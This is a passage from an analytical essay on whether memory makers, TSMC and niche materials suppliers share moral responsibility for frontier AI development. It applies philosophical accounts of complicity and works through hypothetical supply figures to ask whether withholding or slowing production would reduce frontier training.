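The percentages are invented, but the model predicts the same pattern for other values. Whether people disapprove of the memory maker's act should matter much more if they already disapprove of the lab's. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found support for this prediction in two experiments, one with 1,000 people who read about moral rules and the other with 3,000 who read about how organs and machines are supposed to work.

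The memory maker's contribution is equally necessary in all three rows. It looks like a minor cause in the middle row only because people have already decided that selling memory is acceptable. It is therefore circular to argue that the memory maker is innocent because the lab so obviously caused the harm. Supplying a necessary product doesn't make the memory maker guilty either, since the oxygen was also necessary.

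## Does supplying a bottleneck component make a firm more responsible?

The leading labs need HBM to train frontier models, but they also need electricity, and hardly anyone blames a power company for what a lab builds. Holding the memory makers or TSMC responsible without blaming everyone who sells the labs something they need requires an account of when contributing to someone else's wrong is itself wrong. Two well-known philosophical accounts disagree about how much it matters that a contribution was necessary. Both apply here only if frontier development wrongly imposes a serious risk.

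### Four factors in blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make the blame for an act of complicity depend on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- whether the contributor is responsible for its own act, which requires that it acted voluntarily and that it knew, or could and should have known, both that it was contributing and that the main act was wrong;
- how much it contributed;
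- how far it shares the main wrongdoer's purposes.

A firm bears no blame if any of the conditions for responsibility is missing. Shared purpose adds to blame but is not required for it, so a firm that sells memory purely for the money can still be complicit. Lepora and Goodin describe two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps plan the project and one who does a technical job for pay, to someone else's specification. They count both as complicit, despite the great difference in their roles.

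The first factor is how bad the wrong itself is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. What Jim does is worse than what Sam does, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. So a supplier is not excused just because the lab is. A lab's researchers might be excused if they had good reason to think, mistakenly, that their work made AI safer, but that would not excuse a memory maker that had never considered the matter.

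Lepora and Goodin use "complicity" only for people who contribute to a wrong without carrying out any part of it. Making memory is not part of training or releasing a model, so the suppliers are at most complicit. Even if they are complicit, they could be justified on balance, since Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is sometimes the only way to achieve a greater good.

A bottleneck might matter to the third factor, the extent of the contribution. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith lists Lepora and Goodin's six elements of this factor: centrality, proximity, whether the contributor could undo the act, whether the act is one of a repeated series, whether the contributor helped make the plan, and whether contributor and wrongdoer adjust to each other's actions. Lepora and Goodin suggest combining the elements in a weighted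 average to give a score from 0 to 100.

### HBM, CoWoS and the firms behind them

Lepora and Goodin call a contribution definitely essential if the wrong could not happen without it, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in at least one of the ways the wrong might happen. A back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam, even if the first shot kills. Whether a contribution counts as essential depends on what the contributor could reasonably have expected when it acted.

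Centrality is the degree to which a contribution to a wrong is essential. To measure it, one lists the ways the wrong could happen, assigns each a probability, and calculates what share of the total probability comes from the ways that require the contribution.

Suppose that 80% of the likely routes to the next frontier models use HBM and CoWoS, 15% use HBM with other packaging, and 5% use no HBM. Suppose also that one particular HBM maker is essential on only 40% of all routes, because its rivals could replace it on most of the others if it dropped out. TSMC needs a separate calculation because it also makes logic dies. Suppose it makes them for four-fifths of the routes with other packaging and three-fifths of those without HBM.

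| Contribution | Probability of routes on which it is essential | Centrality |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 80% + 15% | 0.95 |
| CoWoS | 80% | 0.80 |
| One HBM maker | 40% | 0.40 |
| TSMC, including its logic dies | 80% + 12% + 3% | 0.95 |

With these invented numbers, HBM is close to essential, but the individual HBM maker is not. TSMC is harder to replace than its CoWoS packaging, because a chip designer that gives up CoWoS will usually still need TSMC to make its logic dies.

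Centrality scores are not shares of blame and do not have to add up to a particular total. If any two HBM makers could always cover for the third, each would score zero, although nobody could build the models if all three stopped supplying memory. Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar case in which a firing squad's four bullets strike the victim's heart at once. No single marksman made a difference, but each was potentially essential, since the other three guns might have jammed. Similarly, while Samsung struggled to qualify its HBM3E, Nvidia depended more on the other two makers.

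A shortage makes individual firms harder to replace. Suppose the three HBM makers ship 50, 33 and 17 million stacks, and the next frontier models require 60 million, for which AI labs can outbid all other buyers. Without the largest maker, the other two ship only 50 million, so the largest is essential. If those two had idle production lines and could raise their output by a fifth, they would reach 60 million, and no single maker would be essential. HBM is equally necessary in both cases, but rivals can replace the largest maker only in the second. This difference in replaceability is the best reason to think that a bottleneck matters to responsibility.

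Whether a supplier is essential depends just as much on how one describes the outcome. Lawford-Smith distinguishes "global labour injustice", which no single shopper causes, from an injustice to a particular worker at a particular time, which a single purchase might cause. In AI, hardly any supplier is essential to somebody eventually training a more dangerous model, because designers would have years to find substitutes. But during a shortage, every HBM maker is essential to the labs having a certain amount of computing power in 2027. The second description seems closer to what critics of the labs worry about, since many object to the speed of development and not only to where it ends. But someone who thinks the danger is the same whenever it arrives has reason to prefer the first.

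Proximity is where an act falls in the chain of causes. Lepora and Goodin hold a contributor less responsible if many chance events and other people's choices still lie between its act and the wrong, because the act is then less certain to lead to the wrong. Many such steps separate an HBM stack from any disaster. Someone has to package it, a cloud company has to buy the accelerator, a lab has to use it for a frontier model, and that model has to do harm despite whatever safeguards are in place.

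This distance reduces the memory makers' responsibility less than it seems to. When every stack of memory already has a buyer, the early steps are almost certain. If an Nvidia accelerator has a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster, and two steps with a 98% chance each separate the memory from the accelerator, the chance for the memory is 4.8%. The uncertain steps come later and are already included in the 5% for Nvidia's accelerator. Reducing the memory makers' responsibility further would require a different argument, for example that other people's free choices reduce a supplier's responsibility even when the supplier can predict them.

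Centrality is also only one of six elements. If all six had equal weight, raising a firm's centrality from 0.40 to 0.95 would add about 9 points to its score out of 100. Lawford-Smith applies the framework to people who buy clothes from sweatshops and expects them to score high on contribution, because their purchases are repeated, hard to undo and sometimes close to the injustice. But each shopper's centrality is close to zero. If ordinary shoppers score high, the scale is unlikely to distinguish a bottleneck supplier well from any other regular supplier. The elements therefore probably need unequal weights, which Lepora and Goodin's formula does not specify.

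### Taking part without making a difference

On the rival account, most of this arithmetic is irrelevant. Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do if they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains that this view conflicts with two principles many people find obvious. One is that we are accountable only for harms our own acts made a difference to, and the other is that we are accountable only for events we control.

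Kutz's central example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, and the firestorm would probably have been much the same if any one crew had stayed home. According to Lawford-Smith, Kutz drew on the testimony of people involved, who felt accountable for what they had done together rather than for the difference each had made. Lepora and Goodin instead say that each crew's bombs were part of the bombing itself, so the crews were joint wrongdoers, which is worse than being complicit.

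Kutz holds that a person is tied to the group by a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something the group does together. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese because they are having a picnic, and neither purchase makes full sense without the picnic. On this account, being a bottleneck doesn't change a supplier's accountability. A firm with idle production lines and a firm that has sold out for three years are equally accountable if they take part in the same project with the same intention.

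Two of Kutz's examples, both described by Pauer-Studer, resemble the position of a component supplier. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit, even with doubts about the company's aims. In the second, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

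Much the same is true of HBM. It is so wasteful of silicon that a memory maker would have little reason to make it except to place it beside a processor that needs extreme bandwidth. Making HBM therefore makes sense as part of a project to build accelerators, but the maker is not necessarily taking part in a project to build frontier models, because accelerators have many other uses. The engineer and Miriam also work inside the organisations whose aims are in question, while SK hynix only sells to a company that sells to the labs.

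Kutz's account faces serious objections. Lawford-Smith points out that it can spread accountability too widely. In one example, a man called Manu kicks over picnickers' plates and spits in their salad to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby. He intends this as a contribution to the game, so on a natural reading of Kutz the players share accountability for it, although they didn't ask him to do it. By the same reasoning, an AI lab would be accountable for anything a memory maker did to speed up production.

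Lawford-Smith also notes that Kutz's account requires a shared aim, and shoppers do not share one with the owners of sweatshops. The account could be loosened so that intending to further someone else's aim is enough. It would still not cover most shoppers, who buy clothes for all sorts of reasons. It might cover a memory maker that designs its product around a customer's next accelerator, depending on what the maker knows and wants.

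Kutz says Miriam could not sustain her excuse psychologically, but Pauer-Studer objects that some people are very good at keeping their work and its consequences apart. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given their organisation's rules and aims. By that standard, "we only make memory" would be a poor excuse for a firm that makes HBM, however sincerely its managers believed it. But the managers could still coherently say that they make memory for accelerators and let others decide how to use them.

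Participation explains, as centrality does not, why three replaceable firms cannot each escape responsibility by pointing at the other two. But it is hard to believe that a contribution's size never matters, and a separate theory may be less necessary than Kutz supposes. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that ordinary causal accounts can handle typical cases in criminal law, but leaves some room for complicity as a separate basis of responsibility. For firms as large as the HBM makers, whose output visibly affects how many accelerators exist, a causal account seems the better place to start.

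### Is the scarce input more to blame?

Lepora and Goodin define centrality by whether an input is necessary, and an input in ample supply can be as necessary as a scarce one. Scarcity plays no part in Kutz's account. So if a firm bears extra responsibility because it supplies the bottleneck component, the argument for that has to rest on something other than these two accounts.

An argument that it does would probably start from how much difference a little more of each component would make. In the hypothetical year described earlier, packaging lines could assemble 1.2 million accelerators, but there was memory for only 1.0 million. Eight more HBM stacks would have allowed one more accelerator to be built, while extra packaging capacity would have added none. If a firm is responsible for the difference it makes, the memory makers seem to bear more responsibility than TSMC's packaging business.

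But this holds only for small changes. If TSMC had closed its packaging lines that year, output would have fallen to zero, just as it would have without memory. Even a 30% cut in packaging would have reduced output to 840,000. Whether an input makes a difference depends on how large a change we imagine, and we have no reason to imagine a small one when assigning blame for past sales.

The marginal argument also implies that a firm's responsibility can change over time even if its own conduct doesn't. Memory probably overtook packaging as the tightest input in 2025, but SK hynix was already selling HBM for Nvidia's accelerators before then. It would be strange if SK hynix had become much more blameworthy that year because TSMC had installed more packaging machines.

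Worse, under the marginal argument a firm could shed blame by contributing more. If the memory makers in the example raise their output by 30%, packaging becomes the binding constraint and the blame moves to TSMC. A firm that expanded cautiously could also become the bottleneck and attract more blame. TSMC's slowness to expand helped make its 3-nanometre wafers scarce, but people who want frontier development to slow down have little reason to blame it for that.

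A defender of the argument could avoid the sudden jumps in responsibility by judging firms as of the time they make their decisions, as Lepora and Goodin do. A company that approves a factory in 2026 for opening in 2028 cannot know which input will be scarce by then. Suppose it could reasonably give memory a 50% chance of being the bottleneck, logic 30% and packaging 20%. A modest 10% increase in memory capacity would then raise expected accelerator output by about 5%, compared with 3% for logic and 2% for packaging. Each firm would bear some responsibility for its decision to expand, and that responsibility would not change if the bottleneck later moved.

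This version is more plausible, but it no longer singles out the firm that happens to be the bottleneck. It also applies mainly to new capacity, rather than to the stacks a firm was already selling. And it doesn't fully avoid the original problem, because a firm's centrality can change without the firm doing anything. SK hynix, for example, becomes less central when Samsung's HBM passes Nvidia's tests. That seems acceptable as long as centrality is one consideration among several and the firm could have foreseen the change.

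Scarcity can matter because of what it leads a firm to do. A memory maker with spare capacity can fill nearly every order, but a sold-out maker has to choose its customers, and it may decide to convert lines that used to make memory for phones. It can be fair to praise or blame a firm for such choices, but not just for being a bottleneck. A firm that simply honoured its old contracts through a shortage would have done nothing new to be praised or blamed for.

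A bottleneck also gives a firm more power over what happens next, since a small cut in its output would immediately reduce the number of accelerators. That power might give it stronger reasons to act, whatever its share of the blame for the past. Lawford-Smith observes that Lepora and Goodin do not say what a complicit party is obliged to do. Whether cutting output would achieve anything depends on how rivals and customers would respond.

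### Seasoning, glass cloth and the regress

If being necessary is enough to make a supplier responsible, the chain of responsible firms has no obvious end. Memory makers need machines to bond their dies, CoWoS modules need a substrate, and the substrate needs film and glass cloth. The firms that make these things depend on others for resin, copper and water. A critic could say that any argument for blaming SK hynix would also apply to much of world industry, and so gives no reason to blame any firm in particular.

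The hardest case is an insulating film made by Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for seasonings. Substrate makers build up the film, called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), in layers between the copper wiring. It lies under every advanced AI chip, including those that cloud companies design for themselves, according to Newspim's *아지노모토 ①버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다* (2026). Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market. *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* (Li, 2026) describes such materials as potentially as difficult to replace as lithography machines and advanced processors.

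On the invented routes, the film would be essential wherever HBM is, and probably on some of the remaining 5% too, so it would score at least 0.95. Ajinomoto, which also sells seasoning, makes nearly all of the film, so it would score about the same. By this measure, it would be more than twice as central to frontier AI as the HBM maker with a score of 0.40.

Ajinomoto may nevertheless have had capacity to spare. In June 2026, its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said the company forecast that its existing film capacity could meet demand until 2030, although AI demand was growing faster than the rest (DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026)). The substrates made with the film are much harder to get. Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that by August, Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies had reserved substrate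 capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. In *The ABF substrate data center roadmap*, Uko (2026) blames the shortage on rising demand and the growing size of accelerator packages.

A supplier can have power over its customers even when its product isn't scarce. In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of chip packaging film by 30%. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs, and Chinese producers were hurrying to get substitutes approved (James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). If the report is right, Ajinomoto can act as a chokepoint even though, by its own forecast, it is not a bottleneck.

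The special glass-fibre cloth used in package substrates is scarce. It barely expands when heated, which helps keep a large package flat. The Japanese firm Nittobo has over 90% of the world market, and the shortage keeps slowing the whole industry's growth, according to 小島 (2026) in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that the shortage should last through 2027.

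Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech, all Taiwanese, are among the firms trying to enter the market. They have to master the glass recipe, draw the glass into fibre, weave the fibre into extremely thin cloth and then win customers' approval. DIGITIMES therefore does not count their new lines as effective supply until yields rise and customers finish testing.

Nittobo plans to spend another 20 billion yen ($127 million) on T-glass cloth, which would bring its capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). That sum is about 0.4% of what SK hynix plans to spend on capacity in 2026 alone. If the supplier of whichever input is scarcest bore the most responsibility, a modest investment in weaving could matter more morally than a memory factory that costs billions. Few people would accept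 that conclusion, but the marginal argument implies it whenever cloth limits production.

It isn't clear how often that happens. Makers of other chips also need cloth for their package substrates, but an accelerator designer may be able to outbid them, as it once could for logic wafers. Part of the shortage may therefore fall on phones and PCs. But the example only has to be possible to show that scarcity is a poor guide to blame.

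Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. This removes part of the regress, because a long list of complicit firms is not a problem if most of them are only slightly complicit. However, centrality alone cannot determine how complicit a firm is. Electricity is necessary on every route to a frontier model, so its centrality would be 1.0, higher than HBM's. Some other factor has to explain why power companies, and perhaps Ajinomoto, bear less responsibility.

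### Does it matter that HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips?

AI specificity, the share of a component's output that goes into AI chips, is the most natural candidate. Epoch AI's figures showed that this share is far higher for HBM and CoWoS than for advanced logic. In the table below, "build-up film" is Ajinomoto's and "glass cloth" is the kind that Nittobo makes. The last row is based on *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026), which reports that makers of older kinds of chips and providers of ordinary packaging are raising prices as AI demand spreads to them.

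| Input | Main suppliers | Scarce in 2026? | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes | Almost all into AI chips |
| CoWoS | TSMC | Yes, though perhaps easing | Almost all into AI chips |
| 3-nanometre logic | TSMC | Yes | Just under 60% to AI |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto | Not by its maker's forecast | Processors of many kinds |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo | Yes | Package substrates of many kinds |
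| Older chips and ordinary packaging | Many firms | Increasingly | Nearly all electronics |

Specificity ranks the inputs roughly as most people would expect, with HBM and CoWoS at the top and general-purpose inputs at the bottom. It also leaves out power companies, which mostly serve homes and other businesses. But it is a poor measure of how much a supplier contributes. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 logic wafers, 12,000 for AI accelerators and the rest for phones and PCs. If every phone and PC maker cancelled its orders, AI's share of the factory's output would rise from 12% to 100%, but the factory would still be making the same 12,000 wafers for AI, so its contribution to AI would not have grown.

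AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers is rising fast, so responsibility based on how specific a product is to AI would shift over time, much as it would if it followed the bottleneck. But AI's share rises partly because TSMC accepts the orders, whereas a firm can become the bottleneck through other firms' decisions.

Specificity is more useful as evidence about the second of Lepora and Goodin's factors, whether the supplier could and should have known what it was contributing to. A maker of copper wire may not know that some of it ends up in a data centre, but an HBM maker must know that its memory ends up in accelerators. HBM makers therefore can't use ignorance of where their product goes as an excuse, though what they know about the dangers is a separate question.

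How specialized a product is also affects what a supplier would give up by stopping and whom it would hurt. An HBM maker that closed its HBM lines would deprive few customers outside AI, but a power company that shut down a regional grid to stop an AI lab would also cut off hospitals. Serious harm to bystanders is a good reason to keep supplying, so general-purpose suppliers will more often be justified in continuing, even when they are complicit.

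The share of a supplier's output that goes to AI can mislead, because the supplier's responsibility depends on whether it can tell its customers apart. TSMC makes each logic die to a particular customer's design, so it could turn down an accelerator and go on making phone chips. It therefore had little excuse for supplying the 12% of its wafers that went to AI in 2025 just because the other 88% went elsewhere. Ajinomoto sells film to substrate makers, who use it under many kinds of chip. Nittobo's customers include makers of copper-clad laminate, which other firms turn into circuit boards and substrates. Both would find it harder than TSMC to refuse only the labs. The reported cut to China suggests that Ajinomoto can restrict sales by country, but it would need its customers' help to restrict them by use.

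A component's AI specificity also overstates how much of it serves frontier model development, the activity critics object to. Accelerators run translation, medical research and ordinary chatbots as well as frontier training. If a quarter of their work went into developing frontier models, at most about a quarter of all HBM would serve that purpose. HBM would still rank above advanced logic, since the same fraction applies to both, but the other uses weaken any comparison between an HBM maker and a firm whose product has only a harmful use.

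Specificity therefore doesn't stop the regress at any sharp point. It does help explain why the HBM makers and TSMC bear more responsibility than Ajinomoto or a power company, mainly because they can see where their product goes and could withhold it from AI with less harm to everyone else. TSMC's logic business belongs in the same group, despite its many other customers, and none of these judgments depends on which input is scarce.

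Nittobo first expected 5G equipment to drive its growth. It was wrong, but the capacity it had added paid off when AI demand arrived. Nobody could sensibly blame its managers for building looms whose output later turned out to limit AI. They are now spending 20 billion yen to add capacity in response to orders from AI chipmakers. If frontier AI development is wrong, they are more to blame for this expansion than for the earlier one, even though both produce the same cloth.

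## Would refusing orders or expanding more slowly reduce frontier AI development?

A memory maker that came to think frontier AI development was wrong could refuse orders for HBM or build fewer factories. Rivals could replace little of the memory it withheld over the next year, because they have little to spare, but they could replace much more of what it withheld in 2030. Even if the number of AI chips did fall, this might not affect the labs' biggest training runs, which use a small part of the world's AI computing power.

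### "If we did not supply it, someone else would"

William MacAskill (2014) defends a version of this reply in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a paper about whether people may take morally controversial jobs to give away the salary. He argues that someone else would usually fill the post and do much the same work, so taking the job adds far less harm than the work itself causes. By the same reasoning, if Samsung would have sold Nvidia any stacks that SK hynix withheld, SK hynix's sales added almost nothing to the number of AI chips.

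Bernard Williams (1973) argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* against judging a choice only by its outcomes. In his example, an older colleague tells George, a chemist who badly needs work, about a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and speed up the research. If only outcomes matter, George should clearly accept. Williams disagrees, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and George cannot treat his deep convictions as just another preference to be outweighed.

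Williams's objection applies better to an engineer at SK hynix than to the company itself, because it rests on the connection between a person's convictions and actions. A company with thousands of shareholders has no convictions in that sense. For the company, it matters more whether the defence is factually true.

Rivals usually replace only part of the HBM that a maker withholds. If they replace a fraction *r*, total supply falls by the quantity withheld multiplied by (1 − *r*). When rivals have idle lines, *r* is close to 1, and the defence that they would supply the HBM anyway holds. If every maker has sold out, *r* starts near zero and rises over years as rivals convert ordinary DRAM lines and finish new factories. The defence may have been right in 2023, when packaging was the tighter limit, but in late 2026 it is probably wrong about the next few quarters.

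A memory maker that wants fewer AI chips in the world has to produce less HBM in total, because turning away one customer mainly changes who gets the memory. Suppose SK hynix refused to sell to Nvidia but kept its lines running. It would sell more to other chip designers, and Nvidia would outbid some of those designers for Samsung's and Micron's memory. Once the chip designers had tested their new suppliers' stacks, the world would have nearly as many accelerators as before.

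### Withholding a tenth of one maker's output

In the hypothetical year described earlier, memory makers ship 8 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.0 million accelerators. Suppose one maker supplies half of them and withholds a tenth of its output, or 400,000 stacks. If rivals replace none of these, total supply falls by 5%, to 7.6 million stacks, enough for 950,000 accelerators. Whether accelerator output falls, and by how much, depends on how many accelerators the other inputs would have allowed.

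| Accelerators that logic and packaging allow | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 million | 1.00 million | 0.95 million | −5% |
| 0.97 million | 0.97 million | 0.95 million | −2% |
| 0.90 million | 0.90 million | 0.90 million | none |

If rivals replaced a quarter of the missing stacks, the fall in the first row would shrink to 3.75%. The second row probably best matches late 2026, when all three inputs seem to have been close to their limits.

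If TSMC withheld a tenth of its packaging capacity in the original hypothetical year, output would not change, because it could still package 1.08 million accelerators, more than there was memory for.

Chip designers could also respond to a cut in memory supply by putting less memory in some accelerators. Moving 15% of accelerators from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks would save 5% of the DRAM dies, so a 5% cut might not reduce the number of accelerators.

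Even losing the full 5% would cause only a brief delay. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, growth makes up a 5% loss in about three weeks. A maker that withheld a tenth of its output every year would keep the world about three weeks behind where it would otherwise be, at considerable cost to itself.

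### From fewer chips to less frontier training

Most AI chips do not train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much computing power five leading labs were using.

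| Lab | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together these come to 6.1 million, or about 38% of the total. The labs use this computing power to answer users' requests as well as for research and training. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between these two uses in 2025. If the other four labs did the same, about 19% of the world's AI computing power went to research and training at the five labs.

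The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, takes only a fraction of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for about 12% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

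Applying OpenAI's 10% to all five labs would put their final training runs at about 2% of the world's AI computing power, averaged over a year. OpenAI's alone would be about 0.5%. This estimate is rough. It mixes 2024 spending with 2025 capacity, and a dollar buys less computation in experiments than in a final run because chips sit idle more often between experiments. If chips took six months instead of three to enter service after sale, the world total would drop to 12 million H100s and the five labs' share would rise to about half, but final runs would still be a small part of the total.

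A lab could therefore lose 5% of its chips and still train its next model on schedule by serving fewer users or running fewer experiments. Labs also have some slack. Epoch AI found that growth in the largest training runs had slowed while companies kept building data centres, which left more computing power available relative to the size of a run.

The leading labs might not lose any chips, because they could outbid other buyers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that a megawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $10–15 million, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). If it earned that much, Anthropic could pay three times the $15 million price and still cover the cost. Companies that run freely available models on rented chips earn much less per megawatt,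 so they would drop out of the bidding first.

*The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar division among memory buyers. The largest firms can absorb higher prices and have multi-year contracts, while smaller companies, universities and even governments get less computing power. According to Epoch AI, five large companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so many smaller users depend on what those companies choose to rent out.

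Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, of which the labs use 40 and everyone else uses 60. If supply falls by 5 units and the labs outbid the others, the labs still have 40 and everyone else has 55, a loss of about 8%. A cut meant to slow the labs would then mainly harm other users, including academics who study the safety of AI models.

But there are three reasons to expect a shortage to have some effect on the labs. First, it raises the price of computing power, so a lab's money buys less of it. Second, labs use revenue from customers to pay for training, so a lab that protected its training run by serving fewer users would have less to spend on the next one. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more computing power. Third, labs use experiments to decide what to put in a final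 training run, so cutting experiments could slow progress even if the final run went ahead.

The labs' share of computing power is also growing quickly. Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and expected them to take 40–50% in 2027. Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which the two start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

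Once the labs use 80 of the 100 units, a cut is harder for them to avoid. If the other users absorbed a cut of 5 units, they would lose a quarter of their computing power, and those still buying would presumably be the ones willing to pay most. A cut of 25 units would reduce the labs' computing power even if the other users gave up all 20 of their units. Patel thinks that by 2028 the two labs would need to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get as much as 70% of new capacity.

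A 5% cut in 2026 would therefore probably have little effect on frontier training, while the same cut in 2029 could have considerably more. But a supplier acting alone may not achieve that larger effect, because its rivals will have had time to replace it by 2029.

### Building fewer factories

Growing slightly more slowly for several years reduces supply more than withholding a tenth of this year's output. Suppose all HBM makers would otherwise increase output by 50% a year, but the one that supplies half the market chooses 40% instead, which it can do without breaking a contract or closing a production line. If nobody makes up the difference, total supply is 3% lower after one year, 9% lower after three and 15% lower after five.

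Rivals have more time to respond to slower expansion than to refused orders, however. Samsung cannot replace SK hynix's missing stacks next month, but it can build a factory if it sees that SK hynix has not started one. If rivals filled two-thirds of the gap, the shortfall after three years would be only 3%. The decision about expansion affects more supply, but the replaceability defence is also strongest for it.

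Rivals might not fill the gap, though, because memory makers have been reluctant to build. *Memory Makers Are Strangling the Rest of the Tech Industry*, Tim Culpan's opinion piece in Culpium on the results for early 2026, accuses all three major makers of expanding too little and too late. Culpan predicted in May 2023 that AI companies would buy enormous amounts of DRAM, and he argues that the makers' executives must have seen this demand coming too. In one quarter, SK hynix's DRAM revenue and average price both rose about 65%, so nearly all of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Samsung's prices rose more than 90% while its shipments grew by a few per cent.

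The makers are cautious because of their industry's history. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes the memory business as a series of booms and busts, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the surviving makers learned from their rivals' failures to err on the side of building too little capacity. One reader made the same point in reply to Culpan's article. A factory approved now will open in about two years, and by then the customers who asked for it may have backed out.

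The market research firm IDC thinks the old cycle no longer applies, because each new AI service adds lasting demand. Yet IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes "deliberate capacity discipline" by the makers and says supply "is being managed." IDC doesn't allege an agreement between them, and each could reach the same decision after looking at the same history. If fear of a glut would stop Samsung from building a factory that SK hynix chose not to build, SK hynix cannot justify expanding by saying that Samsung would have done so instead.

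SK hynix's customers want over twice as much HBM as it can supply, so the makers' caution about expanding has probably slowed AI more than withholding a tenth of one company's HBM would. People who want frontier development to slow down may welcome this and count Culpan's complaint in the makers' favour, though nothing suggests that the makers were cautious out of concern about AI risk.

A memory maker can also build a factory and use it for something other than HBM. That used to mean giving up profit, but Chiam and colleagues reported that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM by March 2026. For at least part of that year, a memory maker could have declined extra HBM orders, made memory for servers and PCs instead, and lost little or no profit.

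This weakens the excuse that shareholders would never have allowed restraint. But restraint cost little only because HBM prices had not caught up with ordinary memory prices. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) describes the surge in ordinary memory prices as leverage for SK hynix to charge more for HBM4, and SK hynix has since said that its 2027 contracts will narrow the price gap. Turning down HBM orders will probably cost more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

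### Phone and PC buyers

Memory makers already choose between AI companies and other customers. When Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, it said it wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments" (Burch 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*). Phone and PC buyers have paid higher prices because of such choices, and IDC's December 2026 forecast suggests they will pay even more.

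| IDC forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | down 14% | down 12.6%, to 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | up 28.7% | up 16.5%, to $682 |
| PC shipments | down 13.9%, to 255 million | down 11.2%, to 227 million |

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, reports these figures for phones and PCs. Over the two years, the average phone price would rise by half. Part of that rise comes from cheap phones disappearing, since IDC expects individual brands to raise prices by only 10–30% in 2027. But for someone who can only afford a cheap phone, its disappearance is worse than a price increase. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Willison notes that phones under $100 matter most in Africa and South Asia.

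IDC says that demand from AI data centres is the main cause, and that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Hunt (2026) writes in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that PC sales would not recover even if demand from AI weakened.

Refusing HBM orders and expanding more slowly have opposite effects on phone and PC buyers. If a maker switched HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, there would be more memory for phones and PCs, but the gain in the invented case would be small. According to Willison, HBM was due to take about 20% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026, so 5% of all HBM is about 1% of all DRAM wafers. Moving those wafers would increase ordinary DRAM output by just over 1%, and servers might take much of the increase. If the maker left the lines idle instead, phone and PC buyers would gain nothing.

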